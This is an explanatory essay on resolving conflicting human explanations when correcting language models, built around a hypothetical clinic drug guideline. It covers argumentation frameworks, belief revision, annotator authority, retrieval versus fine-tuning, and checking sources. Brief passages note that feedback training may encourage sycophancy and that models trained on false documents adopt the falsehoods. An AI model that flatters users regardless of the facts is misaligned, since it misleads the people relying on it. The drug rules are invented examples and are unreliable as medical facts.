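*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides the usual way to formalize the comparison of reasons. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R lists which arguments attack which. If ten people give the same reason, it counts as one argument in A.

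There are several rules for deciding which arguments to accept. The most cautious one gives the grounded extension, which takes three steps to find:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all rejected, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

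Sometimes this set is empty. Cocarascu and Toni (2016), in *Argumentation for Machine Learning*, describe a case where two training examples assign different labels to the same input. Each attacks the other and nothing breaks the tie, so the grounded extension is empty. A less cautious rule yields two acceptable sets, one for each label, and both classify a second input the same way. The contradiction therefore doesn't have to affect everything the system has learned. An empty result is a sign that developers need another reason, or someone with the standing to decide.

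### Why a limit of scope gets lost

Suppose the clinic's file contains three reasons. Reviewer 2 cites an old leaflet that permits drugs A and B together. The pharmacist cites the March 2026 guideline, which forbids the combination. Reviewer 3 points out that the guideline covers only patients over 65.

The guideline and the leaflet contradict each other, but the developers keep only the guideline's attack on the leaflet because the leaflet is older. (Some systems that Cocarascu and Toni survey similarly delete an attack from the less preferred argument.) Reviewer 3's remark attacks the guideline.

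Nothing attacks the remark, so it is accepted and the guideline is rejected. The leaflet then has no accepted attacker, so it is accepted too. The framework now permits the combination for everyone, including a 70-year-old whom the guideline was written to protect.

The remark had two effects, one of them unintended. *Argumentation Frameworks with Attack Classification* (Vassiliades, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attack in Dung's framework creates a conflict but can also defend a third argument. The framework also ignores each argument's content, so it can't record that the guideline is wrong for some patients and right for others. Leaving out the attack doesn't help, because the guideline then applies to everyone.

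| How the developers record the age limit | Result for a patient of 40 | Result for a patient of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| As an attack on the guideline | Permitted | Permitted, against the guideline |
| As a remark that attacks nothing | Forbidden, though the guideline doesn't cover this patient | Forbidden |
| As a condition inside the guideline's argument | Permitted by the leaflet | Forbidden |

The last row requires arguments with conditions. The leaflet becomes "if a patient takes A and B, the combination is permitted", and the guideline becomes "if a patient takes A and B and is over 65, it is forbidden". Cocarascu and Toni describe a method in which one rule attacks a second if their conclusions differ and the first rule's conditions include all of the second's. The guideline therefore defeats the leaflet for a patient of 70 and does not apply to a patient of 40.

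Preferring the more specific rule can also give the wrong answer. If the 2026 guideline had withdrawn the combination for everyone, an old leaflet permitting it "for adults under 65" would still be chosen because it is more specific. Developers have to check which source is current before they compare conditions.

The corrected answer should depend on the patient's age. The assistant should say that patients over 65 must not combine the drugs, because a March 2026 guideline withdrew the combination after a trial found kidney damage. It should add that the guideline doesn't cover younger patients, and that only an old leaflet permits the combination for them. Their omission from the guideline is weak evidence of safety, so the pharmacist may want to read the trial before anyone trains the model on the part about younger patients. If the user hasn't given an age, the assistant should ask for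 it or give both answers.

### Letting arguments overrule a classifier

In *Using Argumentation to Improve Classification in Natural Language Problems* (2017), Carstens and Toni used arguments to correct a classifier's output. They had already tried this in *Improving Out-of-domain Sentiment Polarity Classification using Argumentation* (2015) on a harder version of sentiment classification, in which a classifier trained on one kind of text, such as film reviews, has to judge another, such as tweets. In the 2015 system, an ordinary classifier first labels the text as positive or negative, with a score for each label. The system then looks for arguments that apply to the text and uses them to recalculate the scores.

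Cocarascu and Toni use the example of a tweet by someone who is "more depressed than you could ever imagine" about missing a trip to Las Vegas and hates having to be financially responsible. The classifier wrongly labels it positive, with scores of 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative. Two arguments support a negative label, one of which is that the text contains "hate". Together, they could raise the negative score to 0.75 and so reverse the label.

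The 2015 system had 6,815 arguments, each based on one word from an existing list of positive and negative words. It raised the F1 score by an average of 7.33 points and at most 14. F1 combines the share of a label's true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that label that are right. Cocarascu and Toni report that, in the best case, accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. On a second task, deciding whether one piece of text supports or attacks another, they report gains of only 0.006% to 0.022%.

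These arguments are much simpler than the pharmacist's. Every example that Carstens and Toni print has the same strength, 0.4, because they had no good way to set strengths individually. They chose strengths for groups of arguments by checking which values gave the most accurate labels. This works when there are many texts with known answers, but it doesn't help decide how strong a new guideline should be. The arguments also leave the classifier unchanged, so it would make the same mistake again without them.

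An older method, argument-based machine learning, does put people's reasons into training. An expert attaches a reason to a training example, and the program may learn only rules that take that reason into account. In one example, a bank has approved a loan to a rich, blond applicant who doesn't pay regularly. From the label alone, the program might learn to approve anyone with blond hair. If the expert adds "because the applicant is rich", the rule has to include wealth.

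Experts need to explain only the examples that the program's current rules get wrong. The program can find these examples, request reasons for them, and retrain. According to Cocarascu and Toni, this raised performance from 60% to 80% on one medical dataset and from 52% to 82% on a larger one. Reasons also made up for some bad labels. On a dataset about welfare benefits, the method was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the same program without reasons, and 3.3 points more accurate when the researchers had replaced labels at random in 20% of the examples. This worked because the program learned readable rules, to which an expert's reason can be added directly, unlike a language model's weights.

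### Revising a set of rules

Belief-change theory is the study of what a reasoner should give up when a new statement contradicts its existing beliefs. Rago and Martinez (2024) apply it to human feedback on classifiers in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*. They represent a classifier as two sets of rules. One lists known cases and their labels, and the other contains general rules extracted by an explanation method. Feedback is another rule, of the form "if these conditions hold, the label is one of these". Two rules conflict if some case meets the conditions of both and no label satisfies both.

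In their account, how much a new rule should count depends on the stage of the project. A developer who is debugging a model wants it to accept every correction. When a group of experts evaluates a model before release, their feedback and the existing rules deserve similar trust. After release to many users, the existing rules take priority.

The theory's requirements are postulates that constrain the result of a revision but not the method. Rago and Martinez examined five of these postulates.

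| Postulate | What it requires | Development | Evaluation | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The revised set accepts the new rule | Suitable | Needs relaxing | Needs relaxing |
| Inclusion | Nothing is added except the new rule | May need a new version | May need a new version | Needs relaxing |
| Consistency | The revised set has no conflicts | Needs relaxing | Needs relaxing | Needs relaxing |
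| Relevance | An old rule goes only if it contributes to a conflict | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| Uniformity | Two new rules that conflict with the old ones in exactly the same way leave the same old rules in place | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |

The relaxed form of consistency requires only that feedback not add a conflict to a set that had none, so a reviewer isn't responsible for repairing old contradictions.

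Inclusion causes a problem in the clinic. Suppose the existing rule is "A and B together: safe", and the pharmacist's feedback is "A and B together, patient over 65: unsafe". The two conflict for a patient of 70. To accept the feedback, the system must drop the old rule, which leaves it with no rule for a patient of 40. The sensible repair is to narrow the old rule to "A and B together, patient 65 or under: safe", but inclusion forbids this because the narrowed rule is neither an old rule nor the feedback. Rago and Martinez propose versions that permit narrowed rules. They also note that relevance, in its standard form, allows only deletion, and they suggest a weaker postulate for systems that need to modify rules.

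Weaker versions of success let a system reject feedback or accept only part of it, which carries a different risk. Rago and Martinez warn that partial acceptance could introduce bias, for example if the system takes a rule meant for a whole population and applies it only to an ethnic minority.

Their priorities also depend on when feedback arrives and who gives it, rather than on how good the reason is. After release, the March 2026 guideline would count as one user's feedback, and the established rules would override it. Favoring established rules protects the system from careless or malicious users, but here it would preserve an outdated rule. Some existing revision methods protect only a chosen part of the knowledge. The clinic could use one of these to protect rules that someone has checked against a current source, and leave the others open to correction.

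The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It treats one rule at a time and leaves a stream of corrections from different people to future work. A revision changes only the logical description of the classifier, so the model keeps giving its old answers. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this gap by how often the model's label agrees with a rule across the known cases the rule covers. If the model still labels eight of ten known patients over 65 "safe", its agreement with the pharmacist's rule is 0.2, and it probably needs retraining.

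### How people revise their own beliefs

Formal theories of belief revision usually favour small changes. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do the same. Participants read a general rule, such as "worried people find it difficult to concentrate", and the fact that someone was worried. They then learned that this person had no difficulty concentrating. Logically, they could restore consistency by giving up either the rule or the fact.

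In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradictions in their own words. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected a rule and 17% changed or rejected a fact. A typical explanation was that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried. In the second experiment, 60 other people received such explanations, said to come from a trustworthy source, and described how they would revise the statements. Of the classifiable revisions, 86% altered a rule or several statements at once.

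The third experiment replaced each general rule with specific cases so the researchers could count the changes. Sixty people made more changes than necessary in 67% of the responses that could be classified. When one change was enough, they made an average of 2.14 in the simplest problems and 2.87 in more complex ones. When two were enough, they made an average of 3.81.

The tasks covered everyday topics, and the researchers designed them so that people would accept the new information. The results therefore don't show how a reviewer reacts to a colleague's unwelcome objection. They do suggest that a reviewer who learns about the guideline will look for an exception to "A and B are safe together", which is what the clinic needs. The same reviewer may also become suspicious of combinations the guideline doesn't mention. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that systems that model human reasoning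 should allow for these larger revisions. That is good advice for predicting what a reviewer believes, but a medical assistant shouldn't copy an overreaction. Developers can ask the reviewer which other answers should change and require a reason for each.

### Who has the right to settle a dispute

Comparing reasons assumes that the best reason should settle a conflict, but for some questions it shouldn't. The three annotator roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discussed earlier, determine who can overrule whom.

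If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them at will. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers took this approach openly in 2022. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If annotators supply evidence, designers are irrational to ignore them without a better reason. If annotators have authority, their decision binds the designers even when the designers think it is wrong.

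A single annotator has no such authority. According to the paper, that authority requires a random or representative group, and the organisation must agree to be bound by the group. Removing people from that group because they disagree with the designers would defeat its purpose.

Applied to the clinic, the roles give different answers for different disputes.

| Dispute | Reviewers' role | Who settles it |
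|---|---|---|
| Does the combination damage the kidneys of patients over 65? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise, on the strength of the evidence |
| Do patients find a phrase offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of patients |
| Should the tone be formal or friendly? | Extension | The assistant's designers |
| Should the assistant support a patient in severe pain who accepts the risk to the kidneys? | Extension or authority | The clinic, or a representative group whose decision it has agreed to follow |

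The paper uses medication dosage as an example of a factual question, on which designers have no advantage over annotators. The last row is a question informed people may never agree on, and treating the reviewers' votes as evidence would wrongly imply that it has one correct answer.

Vague instructions confuse annotators' roles. An annotator judging whether an answer is "harmless" may apply company policy, personal judgement or the community's standards, and the paper suggests that this partly explains why annotators often disagree. It also describes a dishonest form of this confusion, in which a company presents its model's behaviour as the verdict of experts or the public while keeping most of the control. The people responsible for harm then appear less responsible than they are.

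The paper proposes dividing annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers. This doesn't settle how much each question should count when the results conflict. The paper says the same three roles apply to that decision too, which is true, but people can disagree about the weighting as well. Someone at the clinic still has to decide whether a patient's freedom to choose outweighs the risk to the kidneys.

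### Expert adjudication, written policies and deliberation

Expert adjudication suits disputes about facts. In medical labelling, a small panel of specialists may discuss a difficult case until they agree, and their verdict becomes the reference label. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so it makes sense to send them only cases where reviewers gave conflicting reasons. They should also record why they reached their verdict. If they write "unsafe over 65, under the March 2026 guideline" instead of just "unsafe", reviewers can apply the decision to every similar case and know to reopen the question if the guideline changes.

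A written policy is better for recurring disputes. The clinic might adopt the rule "Follow the newest applicable guideline, and state which patients it covers." Reviewers could apply this to hundreds of drug pairs without convening a new panel each time. But a policy favours the people who write it, and someone still has to interpret it.

Constitutional AI uses such a policy to train a model. Designers write a set of principles, a language model uses them to judge outputs, and those judgements replace human rankings. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, choosing the principles extends the designers' judgement, while applying them draws on what the language model learned from its training text about words such as "harmful". In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles. This gives the policy a better claim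 to authority but doesn't supply facts the language model lacks, so a model trained before March 2026 could apply the clinic's rule faithfully and still follow the old guideline.

Deliberation is for disputes about values, where people may change their minds after hearing one another. The best-known test with a language model is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, in small groups that discussed political and social questions. The system works as follows:

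1. Each member of the group writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one.
4. The members criticise the selected statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, though the mediator was another participant rather than a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting members' criticisms instead of just restating the majority's view. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the UK population.

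The Habermas Machine uses people's reasons to write statements, but it chooses among the statements by predicted votes and doesn't check facts. If most of the clinic's reviewers believed the old leaflet, the system could produce a fair, well-written statement that almost everyone endorsed but that was wrong for patients over 65. Wide endorsement is much closer to what the clinic wants when the question is whether a patient in severe pain should be free to accept a known risk. Developers should therefore settle the facts first and share them with everyone who deliberates.

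### From a settled dispute to a retrained model

Most of these methods stop before retraining a model on the result, which is the step that matters for correcting a language model. Carstens and Toni changed a classifier's labels after it had produced them, Rago and Martinez revised a description of a classifier, and the Habermas Machine produced statements for people to read. Argument-based machine learning did retrain a program on experts' reasons, but the program learned short rules.

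Constitutional AI trains language models on general principles rather than on the outcome of a particular dispute. PrivacyAlign comes closer because its judge read annotators' written reasons, but nobody had settled the annotators' disagreements beforehand. None of these studies compares a language model trained on settled reasons with one trained on the original votes.

The clinic could run a small version of that comparison by training one copy of the assistant on the 3 to 2 verdict and another on the conditional answer with its source, then asking both about patients aged 40 and 70. Settling the dispute before training also keeps the developers from teaching the same model both the leaflet's claim and the guideline's, which contradict each other.

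## Deciding whether an explanation adds knowledge and where to store it

Suppose a clinic's assistant gives an answer that conflicts with a March 2026 guideline that patients over 65 must not take drugs A and B together. Before training the assistant on this, its developers should find out why it got the answer wrong. Someone has to supply the fact if the assistant has never seen it, but the developers need a different remedy if it learned the fact and doesn't use it.

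### Missing facts and failures of recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact, then had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right.

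The test for knowing a fact was harder, because the model had to pass the same threshold on each of four questions without seeing the passage. Two questions followed the fact's original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. A wrong answer about something long established is therefore often a failure of recall. These findings don't apply to the guideline, because the researchers chose facts that don't change over time, and reasoning can't recover a document that appeared after training ended.

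### A test for missing knowledge

The following test combines parts of several studies. Nobody has validated it as a whole.

1. Split the explanation into single claims and write four differently worded questions about each. At least one should require the model to apply the claim instead of repeating it, for example by describing a patient of 70 who has taken both drugs since last year.
2. Ask each question eight times, in fresh conversations and without the explanation. Count the right answers, and note whether the wrong ones agree with each other.
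3. Ask again with the explanation in the prompt.
4. Ask again with an irrelevant text of the same length in the prompt, such as the clinic's parking rules.

This gives 32 answers per claim under each condition. *When to Trust Context* (2025) also uses 32 answers, but to a single question. It calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers are right and "maybe known" if at least 30% but less than 85% are.

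Several wordings of a question are necessary because a single one can mislead. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) gave models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for Poland's capital. Rewording the question changed a model's share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

The irrelevant text tests whether a longer prompt alone changes the answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one model repeated the falsehood 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some other models the rate fell, by as much as 39 points. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found a related effect with claims about wind energy. All five models became more likely to accept false claims after reading texts that neither stated those claims nor gave evidence for them. Acceptance of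 false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones.

### What the scores mean

Suppose the pharmacist's full explanation contains four claims, and the assistant gets these invented scores out of 32.

| Claim | No explanation | With explanation | Irrelevant text | Answers without the explanation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial behind the guideline found kidney damage | 1 | 31 | 2 | Scattered guesses | Unknown |
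| Kidneys usually clear drugs more slowly in old age | 17 | 32 | 16 | Right in two wordings, wrong in two | Known but not used |
| A patient of 70 must not take A and B together | 0 | 19 | 0 | "Safe" every time | Known and contradicted |
| Patients who took both drugs need a kidney test | 14 | 26 | 25 | Mixed | No sign that the content helped |

The assistant has no information about the trial, but it has some about ageing kidneys, since it answers correctly in two of the wordings. For the kidney claim, the developers could have it reason before answering or train it to recall the fact in more situations.

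The third claim conflicts with something the assistant has learned, probably from the old leaflet. Even with the guideline in the prompt, 13 of 32 answers still follow the leaflet. The most common answer is now right, so looking only at that answer would miss these errors. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer measure of how far a text moves the whole distribution of a model's answers towards a chosen target.

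In the last row, the parking rules worked almost as well as the explanation. With only 32 answers, a difference of one or two is too small to be meaningful.

The assistant may also score high with the explanation just by copying from it, so one question should require applying the claim. An explanation often needs to supply only a missing premise. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that wrongly answered whether a whale has a belly button. When a user told it that mammals have belly buttons, it corrected its answer by combining this with a fact it already had, that a whale is a mammal.

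### When people have nothing to add

For some tasks, people may be unable to tell a model anything it doesn't already know or couldn't work out from the question. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, raised this possibility and set out a framework for when explanations help. They describe training as a search for the most probable weights θ, given the inputs X and the correct outputs Y:

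p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ).

The first factor on the right measures how well the weights predict the correct outputs. The second, called the prior, is how plausible the weights were before the model saw these examples. An explanation can enter this formula in three ways:

- As a target, it becomes part of Y, and the model learns to write the explanation as well as the answer.
- As an input, it joins X, and the model reads it before answering.
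- As a prior, it changes p(θ) by making some weights more plausible than others. XMD's penalty on word scores works like this.

The studies Hase and Bansal reviewed had found no gain in accuracy from using written explanations as training targets. Hase and Bansal preferred to use explanations as inputs. Since nobody will be there to explain each new case, their system looked up explanations that people had given for earlier cases.

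They tested it on an artificial task. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the answer depended on whether one number appeared more often than another. A code in the list determined which two numbers to compare, and the explanation named them. With 500 codes and ten examples of each, a model without explanations scored below 65%. Ten times as many examples raised this to 87%, while looking up explanations raised it above 98%. But when there were only a few codes, each with many examples, the model learned the rules from the examples and did as well as if it had been given them.

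On three real datasets, looking up explanations brought no statistically significant improvement. Hase and Bansal suspect that at least one of six conditions failed:

1. The explanation and the input together reveal something useful that the model can't infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links the explanation to new questions.
3. The explanation is relevant to cases other than its own.
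4. The model can interpret it.
5. The model is already fairly good before the lookup system starts learning.
6. The lookup system is already fairly good before the model starts learning.

In the clinic, drug names link a patient's question to the pharmacist's correction. If the correction uses generic names and patients ask about brand names, the lookup may miss the correction. In the artificial task, removing the code from the inputs cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.

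### What later experiments changed

Hase and Bansal expected models to need fewer explanations as they stored more knowledge, but to get more out of the ones they did need as they became better at reading. Results from 2026 fit both predictions. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts containing six worked examples, with or without explanations. The table shows average accuracy on four of their six tasks.

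| Task | Examples only (%) | With human explanations (%) | With the better of two sets of model-written explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 91.6 |

Human explanations made little difference on the two tasks that had them, which suggests that people had little to add. The large gains came on sarcasm and logic. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so explanations of the puzzles can't have supplied a missing fact. They probably showed the models how to work through the problem. The content of the explanations mattered, because swapping them between examples usually lowered accuracy, by an average of 4 to 10 points depending on who or what wrote them.

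Gains from training are even harder to interpret. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Training on ratings with explanations beat training on ratings alone in all 18 comparisons. When the researchers replaced the explanations with random words taken from them, training usually still beat ratings alone, although the real explanations did best. The researchers suggest that the extra words act as noise that stops the model from fitting its training examples too closely. So if the clinic's assistant improves after training on the pharmacist's reasons, its developers should compare it with a copy trained on scrambled reasons before concluding that it learned about the guideline.

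### Training a model to use feedback in conversation

When the assistant keeps following the leaflet with the guideline in its prompt, the problem is no longer a lack of information. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat the use of feedback as a skill that models can learn. Their method, reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F), works as follows:

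1. A "student" model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, a "teacher" model gives a hint. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the solution or the results of software tests. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer.
3. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of turns.
4. The student gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 if it runs out of turns. Training adjusts its weights to earn more reward.

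Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with RL2F on mathematics problems, then tested it with a teacher on visual puzzles, programming and language puzzles. Its average score rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem, left the average at 31.9%. Before RL2F, the model kept giving the same wrong answer to a differential equation despite precise corrections. Afterwards, it worked through the hints and solved the problem.

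RL2F might help the assistant act on the pharmacist's objection. However, the teacher in these experiments always had the right solution, so the student had no reason to learn when to reject a hint. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the method could encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. RL2F also changes the weights to make a model better at using corrections but doesn't save the corrections, so their content is lost when the conversation ends.

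### Four places to keep the knowledge

Early systems often avoided retraining because it was expensive. MERCURIE, a 2021 system by Madaan and colleagues, left the original model unchanged and trained a second model to repair its explanations. The original model drew a diagram of causes and effects, and the second model redrew it using feedback in ordinary language that pointed out repeated entries. Repeated entries fell from 2.11 to 1.25 per diagram. A classifier given the repaired diagrams was at least 1.2 percentage points more accurate than one without diagrams. After people judged the first 100 diagrams, a simple program generated the feedback, which identified faults without adding facts.

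The clinic needs to store the fact itself and can do so in four ways. It can put the pharmacist's explanation in the prompt. It can keep corrections as separate entries in an external memory, where a program looks them up when a similar question arrives. It can use document retrieval, which searches the original sources, such as the guideline, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Or the developers can train the fact into the model's weights.

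| Place | Cost | Reach | Reversing it | Privacy | Two disputed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Little to set up, but the model must process the text every time | One conversation, or all of them if the text is in the standing instructions | Delete the text | Users may get the model to repeat it | Yes, with sources, if there is room |
| External memory | Someone must write and maintain the entries | Questions that the lookup matches | Delete the entry | Access limits can apply to each entry | Yes, as separate entries with sources |
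| Document retrieval | Building a search index and keeping it current | Questions for which the search finds the right passage | Remove the document | Access limits can apply to each document | Yes, if the search finds both |
| Weights | Training and testing | Potentially every conversation, with no search | Restore an earlier copy or retrain | Hard to limit by user or to delete | Poorly, because the link to each source is unreliable |

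The privacy column is based on how each option works, not on an experiment. The other entries have some support in the literature. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its source. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) describes updating a search index as far cheaper and faster than retraining.

Training now takes fewer resources, though. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that this cuts the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Removing the added weights to undo one correction restores the original model, but it also removes every other correction stored in them.

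External memory suits the clinic's disputed claims best, provided that the assistant doesn't blend them. Hase and Bansal's system calculates the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y | x) = the sum over explanations e of p(y | x, e) × p(e | x),

where p(e | x) is higher for explanations that resemble the question. Suppose a question about a patient of 70 matches the guideline with probability 0.7 and the leaflet with 0.3. If the assistant answers "unsafe" 95% of the time after reading the guideline and 5% after reading the leaflet, the total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. It would call the combination safe for about a third of such patients. It is better to put both entries in one prompt, with their dates and age limits, so that the assistant can see which one applies. Hase and Bansal found some support for this when they split each explanation into two parts. Reading the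 parts as one text gave 4.6 percentage points more accuracy than processing them separately and averaging.

Document retrieval suits knowledge that changes quickly, needs citations or must follow an official source, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A drug guideline fits all three descriptions. But *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* warns that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. A model may also fail to use the right passage. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this failure with 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, 62 of them from the US Food and Drug Administration.

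### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning on new facts

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with document retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which three older models with about 7 billion weights each had not seen in training. Each question required combining several pieces of information and had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

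| Model | No new information (%) | Retrieval (%) | Fine-tuning on articles (%) | Fine-tuning on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

Training on the articles achieved little. Training on questions and answers beat retrieval, but those questions covered the same events as the test. Different language models wrote the training and test questions from the same short passages, so some questions in the two sets may have been nearly identical. Practice questions can therefore get facts into the weights, but the clinic can't assume from this result that training on one sentence from the pharmacist would produce correct answers to whatever patients ask.

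*A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval consistently beats fine-tuning for both familiar and new knowledge. This agrees with the results for training on articles but conflicts with those for training on questions, so the form of the training material probably matters as much as the choice between retrieval and fine-tuning.

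*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes two models that received identical training on invented capitals, in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete those sentences, but when the prompt was "Capital of X:", one almost never gave the answer and the other did so for 97.7% of the facts. The difference came from what each had been trained to do before it saw the new facts. A correction stored in the weights could therefore be present in every conversation and still fail when a patient phrases the question differently.

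### Checking the source before storing anything

The test for missing knowledge doesn't show whether an explanation is true. An invented guideline would probably have produced the same scores. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a fluent passage elaborating a false claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer than a bare false statement did, by a median of 19 percentage points.

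The risk is greatest when the explanation goes into the weights. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models then chose the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true documents. Direct questions are therefore a poor guide to how a falsehood will affect decisions. Removing one false detail may not be enough. Some models trained on misleading posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires stopped repeating an inflated number of arrests but still stated that people had been arrested for arson.

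Developers should therefore check the source before they store an explanation anywhere that affects other users. A reviewer's good record on verdicts isn't a substitute. Hartmann and Sonntag pass on a warning that someone who labels a case correctly may still explain it wrongly, because explaining takes deeper knowledge. The clinic could set these requirements:

- The reviewer separates what the source states from what they infer. The pharmacist may have read about the kidney damage in the trial report but be relying on experience when she worries about younger patients.
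- The reviewer gives the exact passage, and a second qualified person opens the original document to confirm that it supports the claim, including the age limit.
- The second person also checks who issued the document, whether a newer edition exists, and whether a supposedly independent source merely repeats the first.
- If nobody can find the source, the claim stays in a queue for investigation, and the assistant doesn't use it.
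- Each stored claim has a date for its next check and a named person responsible for it.

Training a claim into the weights calls for stricter standards, because it will be harder to find and remove later. The claim should be undisputed among people qualified to judge it and unlikely to change soon.

The clinic can add the guideline to its document index today and put the age limit in its external memory. The claim that younger patients may combine the drugs rests on an old leaflet, so the clinic should store it in the memory with that source attached, not in the weights. Training the assistant on the rule for patients over 65 is reasonable if the clinic wants it to follow the rule even when the search fails.

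## Training the content of an explanation into the weights

The clinic's developers now want to train into the assistant the March 2026 guideline's rule that patients over 65 must not take drugs A and B together. The pharmacist can state this in one sentence, but a model seldom learns a fact reliably from so little text. Common facts appear in its original training text many times and in many wordings. According to *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026), simply continuing to train on manuals and technical documents works poorly because they rarely repeat their facts.

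### Turning one explanation into many examples

The usual remedy is to restate the fact in many forms. Question-answer pairs are a good start, since they taught Yang and colleagues' models far more than articles did. From the pharmacist's explanation, the developers could write answers to questions such as these:

- Can a patient of 70 take A and B together?
- Which combination did the March 2026 guideline withdraw for patients over 65?
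- Why did the guideline withdraw it?
- Does the guideline cover a patient of 40?

The question about the 40-year-old patient keeps the age limit in the training data. Without that question, the assistant might learn that the combination is forbidden for everyone.

Developers often have a language model do the rewriting. *PASTA* (2026) turns each news article into paraphrases and question-answer pairs. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model lists the direct and indirect implications of a passage, and each line of the list becomes a training document. *SPA* (2026) expands a small specialist collection of text into a much larger one without knowing which questions people will ask later.

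Paraphrasing quickly increases the volume of training text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) started with 36 documents containing about 211,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Forty-nine paraphrases of each document came to 10.9 million tokens. The paper also used generated blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers that explained the same content in other ways. Pulivarthi and colleagues avoid the work of paraphrasing by replacing random tokens in the text while still training the model to predict the original next token, so each pass over a document gives a slightly different example.

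*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that question-answer pairs help a model both store a fact and learn how to use it, while paraphrases may only help it store the fact.

Automatic rewriting risks adding medical claims that aren't in the guideline. For example, a list of "implications" could include the claim that drug A damages the kidneys by itself. Someone should therefore check the generated examples against the original guideline, especially any that leave out the age limit.

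### How new facts damage old ones

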